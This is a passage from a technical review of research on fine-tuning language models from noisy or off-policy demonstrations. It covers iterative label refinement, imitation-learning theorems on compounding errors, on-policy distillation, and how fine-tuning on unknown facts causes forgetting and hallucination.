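| DPO, responses from two half-data models | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO, responses compared with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
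| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

IPO, cDPO and rDPO are versions of DPO with losses meant to tolerate noisy comparisons, but accuracy still fell with all three. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the judge's errors are systematic, whereas some of the theory behind these losses assumes that labels flip at random.

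The third row addresses a possible flaw in the experiment. The judge learned to reject answers from early versions of Gemma 2B, and the original demonstrations also came from Gemma 2B. In ILR, the judge might therefore favor the new answer because the old one came from Gemma 2B, an advantage that ordinary DPO doesn't have. But DPO also failed when it used comparisons between the policy's responses and the original demonstrations, so the type of comparison alone does not explain ILR's success.

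The judge was still necessary. When the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations without it, performance declined on every task. They suggest this could be a form of model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on their own unfiltered output.

ILR also did better than DPO in the human study, which ran for two rounds, with workers making the comparisons and replacements limited to 10%. This is the more realistic test, but it covers only short answers to general instructions.

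The evidence against preference training is limited to DPO and its variants, since Ye and colleagues did not test PPO. A time limit is also an imperfect substitute for a lack of skill. A hurried worker may leave out a step but would notice it was missing when comparing two answers. Someone who doesn't know the subject may write a wrong answer and also prefer it in a comparison, so ILR would keep the mistake.

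ILR's gains also level off. Later rounds replace fewer demonstrations, and raising the limit from 15% to 20% or 30% left the final accuracy of the demonstrations about the same but made training less stable. A limit of 5% was too slow.

### Fewer mistakes or more familiar text

If the judge chooses well, each replacement demonstration has fewer mistakes than the original. It is also closer to what the policy would write, because a model built on the same base wrote it. In the first simulation, Mistral's or Llama's text replaces text from a smaller model, and in the second, Llama's text replaces text written by people. ILR's gains could therefore come from less noise, from less off-policy data, or from both.

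Replacing demonstrations without a judge brought them closer to the policy's own text but made the policy worse, so similarity alone is not enough to improve it. This is only a partial control, because there was no comparison with replacements that are as accurate as ILR's but come from a different source, such as a person or an unrelated model.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to competition math problems, some written by people and the rest by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model from the same family. To vary the noise, they had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and wrong final answers, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the right answer. The loss at the start of training indicates how unfamiliar the text was to the small model.

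| Solutions used for training | Starting loss | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model-written, right final answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| Model-written, 25% thoroughly flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Model-written, 50% thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| Model-written, 75% thoroughly flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| Model-written, all thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

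Among the model-written solutions, the starting loss hardly changes while accuracy falls from 23% to 8%, so this part of the table shows the effect of noise with familiarity held roughly constant. Training on human-written solutions instead of model-written ones that reached the right answer lowers accuracy by six points, about as much as making a quarter of the model's solutions nonsense, which lowers it by five.

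The solutions with wrong final answers did much better than the thoroughly flawed ones because many were mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten of them and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One counted some combinations of school courses more than once and missed others, but still reached the correct total.

The human and model solutions may differ in more than familiarity, for instance in how many steps they spell out. Chandra and colleagues therefore had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail, and accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the small model, and with 500 test problems, each accuracy can vary by about 1.7 points either way by chance. The gain was larger for Gemma-2-9B, which went from 30% to 37%. All the reported accuracies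 are inflated because they are the highest reached on the test set during training.

### Refinement since 2025

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis in which refinement without a judge has a limit that more data doesn't remove. In its setup, a strong model reads some of the weak supervisor's answers and then writes new ones. The theory treats the strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering, and the model uses the weak answers to infer which one is wanted. If it picks the wrong one 10% of the time, then 10% of the new answers follow it, however many prompts the model relabels. An idealized procedure that corrects for these confusions does converge to the right answers, so the limit comes from the refinement method rather than the weak data. The analysis doesn't include the information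 that ILR's judge adds.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods of learning from weak labels. The labels marked which of two chat responses was better, so the study did not test written demonstrations. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Another of the agents' methods, which reached 0.62, begins much like ILR, by training on each half of the data to relabel the other half.

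The improvement did not carry over when the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a production dataset. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects labels using the base model's own preferences, and those preferences were too weak on the production data to correct much.

### Errors in real human data

Few published studies report error rates for human-written demonstrations. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found flaws in ChatGPT training data previously rated flawless. When Meta checked its paid writers' answers for Llama 2, it compared them with the model's samples but did not count mistakes.

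There is better evidence for labels, which are easier to check than whole answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Standard systems had stayed at 79% to 83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers had a frontier model relabel SemCor, the corpus used to train these systems, and retrained three of them, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled. Each label is a dictionary entry with no wording of its own, so unfamiliar phrasing cannot have held these systems back.

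Human judgments of chatbot responses may be so noisy that a model's own labels work about as well for training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on labels that Llama models had produced without supervision. On math, this gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on verified labels. On Alpaca, where the human labels were judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, training on the models' labels gave 68.0% accuracy and training on the human labels gave 65.5%.

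## A theorem on imitating an expert who makes mistakes

The experiments with hurried writers treated each demonstration as a single answer, either right or wrong. But a long response is a sequence of steps, and a mistake at one step changes the text that all later steps continue from. Researchers in imitation learning, who study such sequences, would call SFT offline imitation because the policy learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. In online imitation, the policy acts for itself and an expert shows it what to do in the situations it reaches.

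A theorem from 2026 connects the two weaknesses of demonstrations. Under its assumptions, off-policy demonstrations without mistakes work well for responses of any length, but even a low rate of random mistakes can make the amount of data needed grow exponentially with response length.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that an imitator can do much worse than its error rate suggests. Suppose a policy departs from the expert's choice at a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, measured in situations that the expert reached. After its first error, the policy may be in a situation that the expert never demonstrated, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. If a response has $H$ steps, the first error can occur at any of them and can spoil up to $H$ steps. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the total loss is therefore at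 most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\leq\;H^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the imitator.

Growth of this kind does occur. Suppose a policy reads a string of zeros and ones and writes, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It works from its own previous output and slips 1% of the time. If someone corrected each output before the next step, the policy would produce one wrong output in 100 steps on average. Without corrections, a slip makes every output wrong until another slip makes them right again. A formula that fits this case, quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), gives about 29 wrong outputs in 100 steps.

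Ross and colleagues proposed an online method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

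In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions in step 2. Otherwise, a poor policy would collect many situations that become irrelevant as it improves.

DAgger's advantage depends on how much loss one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. If that loss is at most $u$, a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself loses at most $uH\epsilon$. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length $H$. But $u$ can be as large as $H$ if a wrong action is irreparable, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for offline imitation.

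### Imitating an expert who makes no mistakes

Ordinary SFT does not have to suffer from compounding errors, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed. They assume that the expert's policy belongs to the set $\Pi$ of policies that the imitator can represent. In the simplest case the expert is also deterministic, meaning that it always continues the same text in the same way. If the total reward for a response lies between 0 and $R$, then training on $n$ demonstrations with the usual SFT loss gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

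$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\leq\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $H$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the imitator loses at most 1.4% of $R$, whether the demonstrations are 10 or 10,000 tokens long. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so in practice another measure of complexity replaces $\log|\Pi|$. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so this complexity need not grow with length.

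The proof considers whole responses instead of single steps. Given the same prompt, the expert and the imitator write the same text until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is writing. The SFT loss adds up over all the tokens in a response, and training on it limits this probability directly. Only a response with a disagreement can lose anything, and it loses at most $R$. The older bound started from an error rate per step, which can be low even when a long response is likely to contain at least one error.

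Foster and colleagues also prove that no online method can improve on this guarantee in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. They describe special cases where online access helps. In one, the expert's first move is random and very hard to imitate, but any first move can be corrected at the next step, so an online imitator can learn the correction and ignore the first move.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, policies that imitated a walking figure or a player of an Atari game did no worse as episodes grew longer, but policies that had to close a series of brackets in the right order did worse. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer series. Length can also matter if no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert. An unavoidable error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can then reduce the total reward by up to about $RH\epsilon$.

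### On-policy distillation

Despite this result, online methods often beat SFT in practice. One of them is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses this loss for each token $y_t$ that the student writes:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

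If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is 3.9. The average penalty over the student's choices is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, often called the reverse KL. As in DAgger, the student gets feedback on text it wrote itself. The feedback also covers every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole response.

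In one example, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because the ice melts. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It gave the wrong final answer no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model. The model then scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that supervised fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach the same score, which would mean on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute, depending on whether the compute for generating the teacher's demonstrations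 is included. The two million figure is an extrapolation, so the saving is uncertain. Qwen's developers had reported results that compare on-policy distillation directly with reinforcement learning. Starting from 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800.

The teacher in the Thinking Machines experiment, Qwen3-8B, was the same size as the student, so a common explanation for such gains does not fit. That explanation is that a small student cannot represent its teacher's policy, which means the guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not apply. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, point out that on-policy distillation also does better when the teacher and student share an architecture, as in this experiment, and propose that the teacher's mistakes are the reason.

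### The theorem with noise

In their model, a clean expert $\pi^*$ performs well, but the learner has access only to a noisy version of it:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

For a language model, $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ is the next token. At each step, with probability $\eta$, a token from the noise distribution $\nu$ replaces the expert's choice. The learner's goal is to match the clean expert, mistakes excluded. Sriraman and colleagues measure its failure by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole responses,

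$$D(P,Q)=1-\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no response in common. When the clean expert is deterministic, the loss in reward is at most a constant times $R$ times this distance.

In the offline setting, the learner receives $n$ complete responses from the noisy expert. Sriraman and colleagues first assume that it knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, so it can search for the clean policy whose noisy version fits the data best. For a deterministic expert and deterministic candidate policies, they prove that, up to a constant,

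$$D(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\;\lesssim\;(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

When $\eta=0$, the bound has the same form as the result for a clean expert. When $\eta=0.01$, the noise multiplies the data needed by about 150 at 500 steps and by about 23,000 at 1,000 steps. When $\eta=0.001$, or one mistake per 1,000 steps on average, the factor at 1,000 steps is 2.7, so noise becomes a serious problem when a typical response contains several mistakes. For stochastic experts, the bound also depends on how much the noise favors tokens that the policies rarely choose.

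Sriraman and colleagues construct tasks on which every offline method needs a number of responses that grows exponentially in $H$, as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$.

In the online setting, the learner writes a response and the noisy expert supplies one token at each point in it. An algorithm called NAIL then brings the distance down to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

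for any expert and any known noise. The number of responses needed now grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples it. The guarantee is still weak for short responses. If the hidden constants are equal and $\eta$ is 0.01, it improves on the corresponding offline bound only beyond about 900 steps. It may also be loose, since the best lower bound that Sriraman and colleagues found grows in proportion to $H$.

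A deterministic expert allows a much better guarantee, even if the learner does not know the noise. Suppose that $\eta$ is at most $\alpha$, and that the noise never gives any single token a probability above $\rho$. As long as $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$, a variant of NAIL achieves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\big(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\big)^2\,n}$$

The result again does not depend on length. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\rho=1$, the worst case, noise increases the data needed by about 4%.

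### Why asking about the learner's own text helps

A task set in a corridor of $H$ rooms shows the offline problem. One action leads to the next room, and any other action leads to a dead end where nothing more can be learned. Two candidate experts behave identically in every room except the last, where one chooses $a_1$ and the other $a_2$. Whenever noise affects the expert's action before the last room, it sends the expert to the dead end.

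If the two experts make no mistakes, one demonstration is enough to tell them apart, because it shows what happens in the last room. A noisy expert reaches that room only with probability $(1-\eta)^{H-1}$. With $\eta=0.01$ and 500 rooms, that is about one demonstration in 150. The other 149 are the same whichever expert wrote them, so no algorithm can use them to tell the experts apart.

An online learner can walk to the last room itself, since both candidates take the same route, and then ask the noisy expert what to do there. In this construction, a noisy action in the last room is equally likely to be $a_1$ or $a_2$, so the expert answers correctly 99.5% of the time and a few queries are enough. Each mistake by the expert affects only one label, because the learner's own action determines where it goes next.

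The general proofs follow the same idea. Sriraman and colleagues prove the offline bound by working backward from the last step. At each step, noise can hide part of the difference between two policies and can reduce the chance of reaching later steps by a factor of $1-\eta$. These factors multiply over $H$ steps. In the online proof, the compared policies label the same text, so both have the same chance of reaching a later step and no such product appears.

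Offline imitation therefore fails because the demonstrations cover some steps too thinly. When many demonstrations reach a step, random mistakes there tend to average out. The later steps of a flawless response are hard to learn because few demonstrations reach them without an earlier mistake.

### Tests on addition and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory with small models as both experts and students. NAIL keeps a weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network, so they used gradient descent on a similar loss. The student generated each response greedily, always taking its most probable token, and the noisy expert gave feedback at each position. They tried both the forward KL divergence, where the student learns to predict a token the expert produces, and the reverse, where the expert scores a token the student produces. In standard on-policy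 distillation, the student instead samples its responses at random.

On the addition task, the model adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes the running total after each one. With $\eta=0.2$, a random digit replaced the expert's digit in a fifth of cases, and after the first wrong total, every later digit was random. Only about 0.3% of demonstrations, roughly 9,000 of the 3 million used for SFT, stayed correct to the end. SFT and both versions of standard on-policy distillation failed to learn the task, while the greedy versions reached perfect accuracy. With no noise, SFT learned fastest, as the theorem for a clean expert suggests.

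This is close to the worst case in the theory, because a demonstration contains nothing useful after its first error. With shorter sums and less noise, SFT sometimes learned faster from slightly noisy demonstrations than from clean ones. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that a few mistakes can help by showing the student unusual situations.

The other task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The expert was Gemma3-1B-IT and the student was Gemma3-270M-IT, which began at 9.09% accuracy. To create noise, the researchers sampled from the expert at temperature 4, which flattens the next-token probabilities so that a token normally 99 times as likely as another is only about three times as likely. The expert's accuracy fell from 59.89% at temperature 1 to zero, and its answers often degenerated into random characters. SFT on these answers left the student below its starting accuracy,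 and standard on-policy distillation also failed. Both greedy versions ended above the starting accuracy.

At temperature 1, all the online methods beat SFT by a wide margin, and the forward versions reached about 40%. The student had about a quarter as many parameters as the expert, so it may have been unable to represent the expert's policy. The expert also got four in ten test problems wrong at this temperature, so it was not a clean expert in the theorem's sense.

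The experiments support asking a noisy expert about greedily written text. They give weaker support to the idea that noise explains why standard on-policy distillation succeeds, because that method failed with the noisy expert on both tasks. Its clear advantage over SFT came on GSM8K at temperature 1, where the difference in model size could also explain the result.

### How human mistakes differ

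The theorem allows the expert's mistakes at a given step to be the same wrong token every time, as long as they happen less than half the time. Repeated queries then still return the right token more often. But online queries would not remove a systematic mistake, because a writer who believes a false rule gives the same wrong answer each time.

Human mistakes may also be less spread out than the theorem assumes. Suppose responses are 500 steps long and writers make a mistake at 1% of steps on average. If every step carries the same independent risk, only 0.7% of responses are free of mistakes. If one writer in ten makes all the mistakes, at 10% of steps, and the other nine make none, then 90% of responses are free of mistakes. The average error rate is the same, but the exponential factor largely disappears. Writers can also reread and correct their work before submitting it, which the model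 does not include.

A human mistake also rarely makes the rest of the text useless. Someone who writes that 7 times 8 is 54, and then adds 10 to get 64, has still shown how to add. Offline learning from human text should therefore be easier than the worst case, although the researchers did not measure by how much.

Online queries are also much harder for people than for models. A teacher model can give the probability of every token in a student's response in one pass. A person would have to read the partial response at each position and supply the next token. At five seconds per token, a 500-token response would take about 42 minutes. The theorem doesn't account for this extra work because it counts responses, not labels. Some of the methods in the experiments also use the expert's exact probabilities, which no person could report.

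### Experts who take over partway

A person could more easily take over a response once and finish it. Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* describes experiments at Scale AI that train coding agents this way, with a stronger language model as the expert. The student starts to fix a bug in a software project. At some point the expert, which can see the student's whole history, takes over and completes the task. Training uses only the expert's part, because training on the student's part lowered performance.

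Coding agents do drift away from their experts. Lauffer and coworkers used a text-embedding model to convert partial attempts into vectors, then compared the student's with the expert's after each turn. The difference grew steadily, even for students trained on the expert's attempts, and was similar for students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Separate sets of the expert's own attempts stayed close to each other.

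DAgger would also address this drift, but it suits such agents poorly. The expert supplies only single actions, so DAgger does not produce a complete attempt that unit tests can check. The expert must also process the history again at each step. With a single takeover, the researchers could run the tests and discard every attempt that failed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, students of both sizes did better after training on these corrections than on the same number of full expert attempts. Mixing the two worked best, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored several percentage points higher with the mixture than with imitation alone. Training on the student's own successful attempts made the larger model worse. Some of those attempts passed every test but showed bad habits, such as reading files unnecessarily. The researchers had to filter out attempts with repeated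 actions or long runs of file reading to keep training stable.

In the corridor example, a single takeover would recover much of the benefit of online queries. Suppose the student can reach any room by itself, and the expert takes over at a random point in a 500-step response. With a 1% error rate, the expert reaches the end without a mistake about 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% when it starts from the beginning. Most of these successes come from late takeovers, which leave the expert few steps to complete. A weaker student would often make a mistake before the takeover, and the expert would then have to correct it.

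The gain in the coding experiments may have little to do with the expert's mistakes, since Lauffer did not vary the noise. The experiments also don't show how well people would continue a model's work. A person has to read and understand the model's attempt first, which makes each correction take longer. The continuation is also on-policy only at its starting point, so after a few sentences the student is again learning to predict text that follows someone else's words.

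## Fine-tuning on text the model would not have written

Fine-tuning on demonstrations with no mistakes can still make a model worse. The theorem about imitating a clean expert guarantees only that, with enough data, the policy will match the expert on the kind of task demonstrated. It does not cover the model's other abilities or its performance partway through training.

### Facts the model does not know

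Suppose a demonstration correctly places a town called Benedict in Hubbard County, and the model did not learn this in pretraining. To fit the demonstration, the model has to state something it has no grounds for. Researchers had long suspected that such training teaches models to hallucinate, or present falsehoods as facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of this on PaLM 2, a Google model that is now long out of date.

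They used short questions and answers built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so the model had no human prose to imitate. To find out what the model already knew, they had it answer each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and measured its accuracy on other questions.

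The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the unknown facts did clear harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the pattern with a regression:

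$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the known ones brings accuracy to 40.6%, and then learning all the unknown ones lowers it to 36.4%.

Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage. On questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. The best training facts were ones the model got right only some of the time.

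In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, also an old model, on 3,200 longer, human-written answers from the OpenAssistant project. Most later experiments use text from other models. An automatic fact checker judged biographies the model wrote before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, with five example biographies in the prompt, 53.1% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 44.7% afterwards. The biographies became longer, and the average number of correct claims rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but false claims roughly doubled from 13.5 to 26.8.

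For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on its own answers, using human answers only as examples in the prompt. Accuracy still fell to 48.5%, so more than half of the drop occurred even without human-written targets. Accuracy was 49.5% when they trained the model on its own answers for instructions that called for facts and on human answers for the rest. This model followed instructions about as well as the one trained only on human answers. On one of the other two fact-checking tests, however, training on human answers did no worse than training on the model's own.

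Lin and colleagues did not check which facts in the human answers were new to the model, but they ran a more direct test in a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, where the outside text came from the same model with a search tool. With search, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without. But SFT on the biographies written with search produced a model with 35.7% accuracy, while SFT on those written without it gave 37.9%. Accuracy fell further, to 23.5%, with DPO when the preferred response always came from the version with search and the rejected one from the version without. As with SPIN, the responses in such pairs differ in author as well as quality. A model without search can copy the level of detail in text written with search, but it can't look the details up.

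### Forgetting or guessing

A fine-tuned model may give wrong answers because it has learned to answer without knowing, or because learning new facts has damaged its recall of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which was responsible. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, but it stayed stable when the unknown facts were left out of training.

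The researchers then invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had plausible names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds required the model to give answers it could not have known, so if a habit of guessing caused the loss of accuracy, both should have caused a similar loss. Training on a million places with plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the coded places lowered it by at most four points.

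With 10,000 facts, the researchers also varied how closely the invented places resembled real cities by replacing parts of each name with code. The damage rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for full names, and was greater when the model's internal representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's knowledge as a single store that links a vector $k$ for each place to a vector $u$ for each country. One training step on a new place with country $a$ changes the score of any country $y$ for an old place by about

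$$\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\big\rangle\;\big\langle k_{\text{new}},\;k_{\text{old}}\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece, to the extent that the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. The theory is only qualitative. It implies that damage grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old ones. By the raw similarities that the researchers measured (0.45 for codes and 0.71 for names), a million codes should then do more damage than 10,000 names, but they did less.

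These experiments make interference a convincing cause of lost knowledge. They are weaker evidence about whether models learn to assert things they don't know, because the model could answer all the test questions before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing would show up on questions the model could never answer, such as the life story of an obscure actor. The biographies in FLAME may reflect such a habit, but nobody has isolated it in these studies.

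If interference is the problem, a developer can add new facts while limiting other changes to the model. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then added a KL penalty to the SFT loss to keep the model's token probabilities on the training text close to the copy's. Forgetting of old facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The penalty also helped on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers an OpenAI model wrote. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points below with the penalty, with no loss in instruction following.

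### Models with settled habits

A post-trained model has its own way of solving problems, and the reasoning style of fine-tuning text can conflict with it, just as facts in the text can conflict with the model's knowledge. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, rather than by humans. These solutions were very different in style from the Qwen model's, averaging 6,132 tokens compared with 659.

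Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, and then slipped again. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit". In their account, the model loses its original way of working before it has mastered the new one, then learns to continue text in the expert's style, and finally overfits the limited set of examples. After one pass, the model had picked up the expert's verbosity but not yet its skill, and its answers to math problems averaged 9,966 tokens, longer than the expert's.

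To limit the disruption, their method, CHORD, trains on demonstrations and on the model's own scored responses at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the CHORD-μ version, the weight $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so training moves from imitation to reinforcement learning. Keeping $\mu$ constant worked less well and could be worse than reinforcement learning alone.

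CHORD-φ instead keeps $\mu$ fixed at 0.1 and weights each token in a demonstration by

$$\phi=p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the policy's current probability for the token. If the weight is held constant during each update, the usual push on a token, $1-p$, becomes $p(1-p)^2$. A token with a probability of 0.01 then gets about a thirteenth of the push of a token with a probability of 0.5, instead of about twice as much. Tokens the model is already sure of also get almost no push, which keeps it from becoming overconfident. The weight depends only on probability, though, so it suppresses a surprising insight as strongly as a surprising error.

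For mathematics, the researchers used 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to call software tools, with 500 demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 and 5,000 problems. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics competitions, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), and tool use.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
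|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| SFT, one pass | 42.5 | 7.8 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| SFT, best version | 55.9 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| SFT (one pass), then reinforcement learning | 52.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| SFT (best version), then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 78.1 |
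| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

A single pass of SFT badly hurt tool use, but reinforcement learning repaired the damage. CHORD-φ did better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning on every reported measure, but by only one to five points. It also preserved more of the model's own style. Its math solutions averaged 2,444 tokens, compared with 6,081 for CHORD-μ.

### Putting demonstrations in the model's own words

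Weighting changes how much the model learns from unfamiliar text. A developer can also replace that text before training. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap* with 48,000 math problems from NuminaMath. That collection mixes synthetic solutions with ones from exams and online forums that were reworked into step-by-step form, so the outside text was partly human in origin.

For each problem, the model writes ten solutions, and if any reaches the right answer, a correct one replaces the reference solution in the training data. If all ten fail, the model is given the reference solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to use it as guidance and solve the problem in its own way. The reference solution stays in the data only if these attempts fail too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28,752 problems at the first stage and 11,620 at the second, and the remaining 7,634 kept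 the reference solution.

On five mathematics tests, ordinary SFT raised this model's average accuracy from 21.7% to 23.2%, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 30.3%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, started at 15.4%. Ordinary SFT lowered its accuracy to 11.4%, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 19.1%.

Rewriting may have helped by removing errors as well as unfamiliar wording, because every replacement had passed an answer check that the original solutions had not. But another result suggests that unfamiliar tokens matter even when the text stays the same. Dynamic fine-tuning, a crude form of importance weighting, multiplies each token's loss by the policy's probability for that token. With this method, the Qwen model trained on the original solutions scored 36.6%, a larger gain than rewriting achieved. The weighting also reduces the effect of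 errors if the model assigns them low probability. Combining it with rewriting gave 42.0%.

The two kinds of replacement contributed about equally. With the weighted loss, using only the model's unaided solutions raised accuracy to 38.8%, and using only the guided ones raised it to 38.4%. The guided solutions were only slightly more probable under the Qwen model than the originals they replaced, with an average log-probability of −259 compared with −281. The unaided solutions averaged −83, compared with −184 for the originals they replaced. These figures are totals over whole solutions, so shorter text would also raise them. The small change for guided solutions suggests that their benefit may not come mainly from being more probable under the model.

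### The same pipeline with another model's responses

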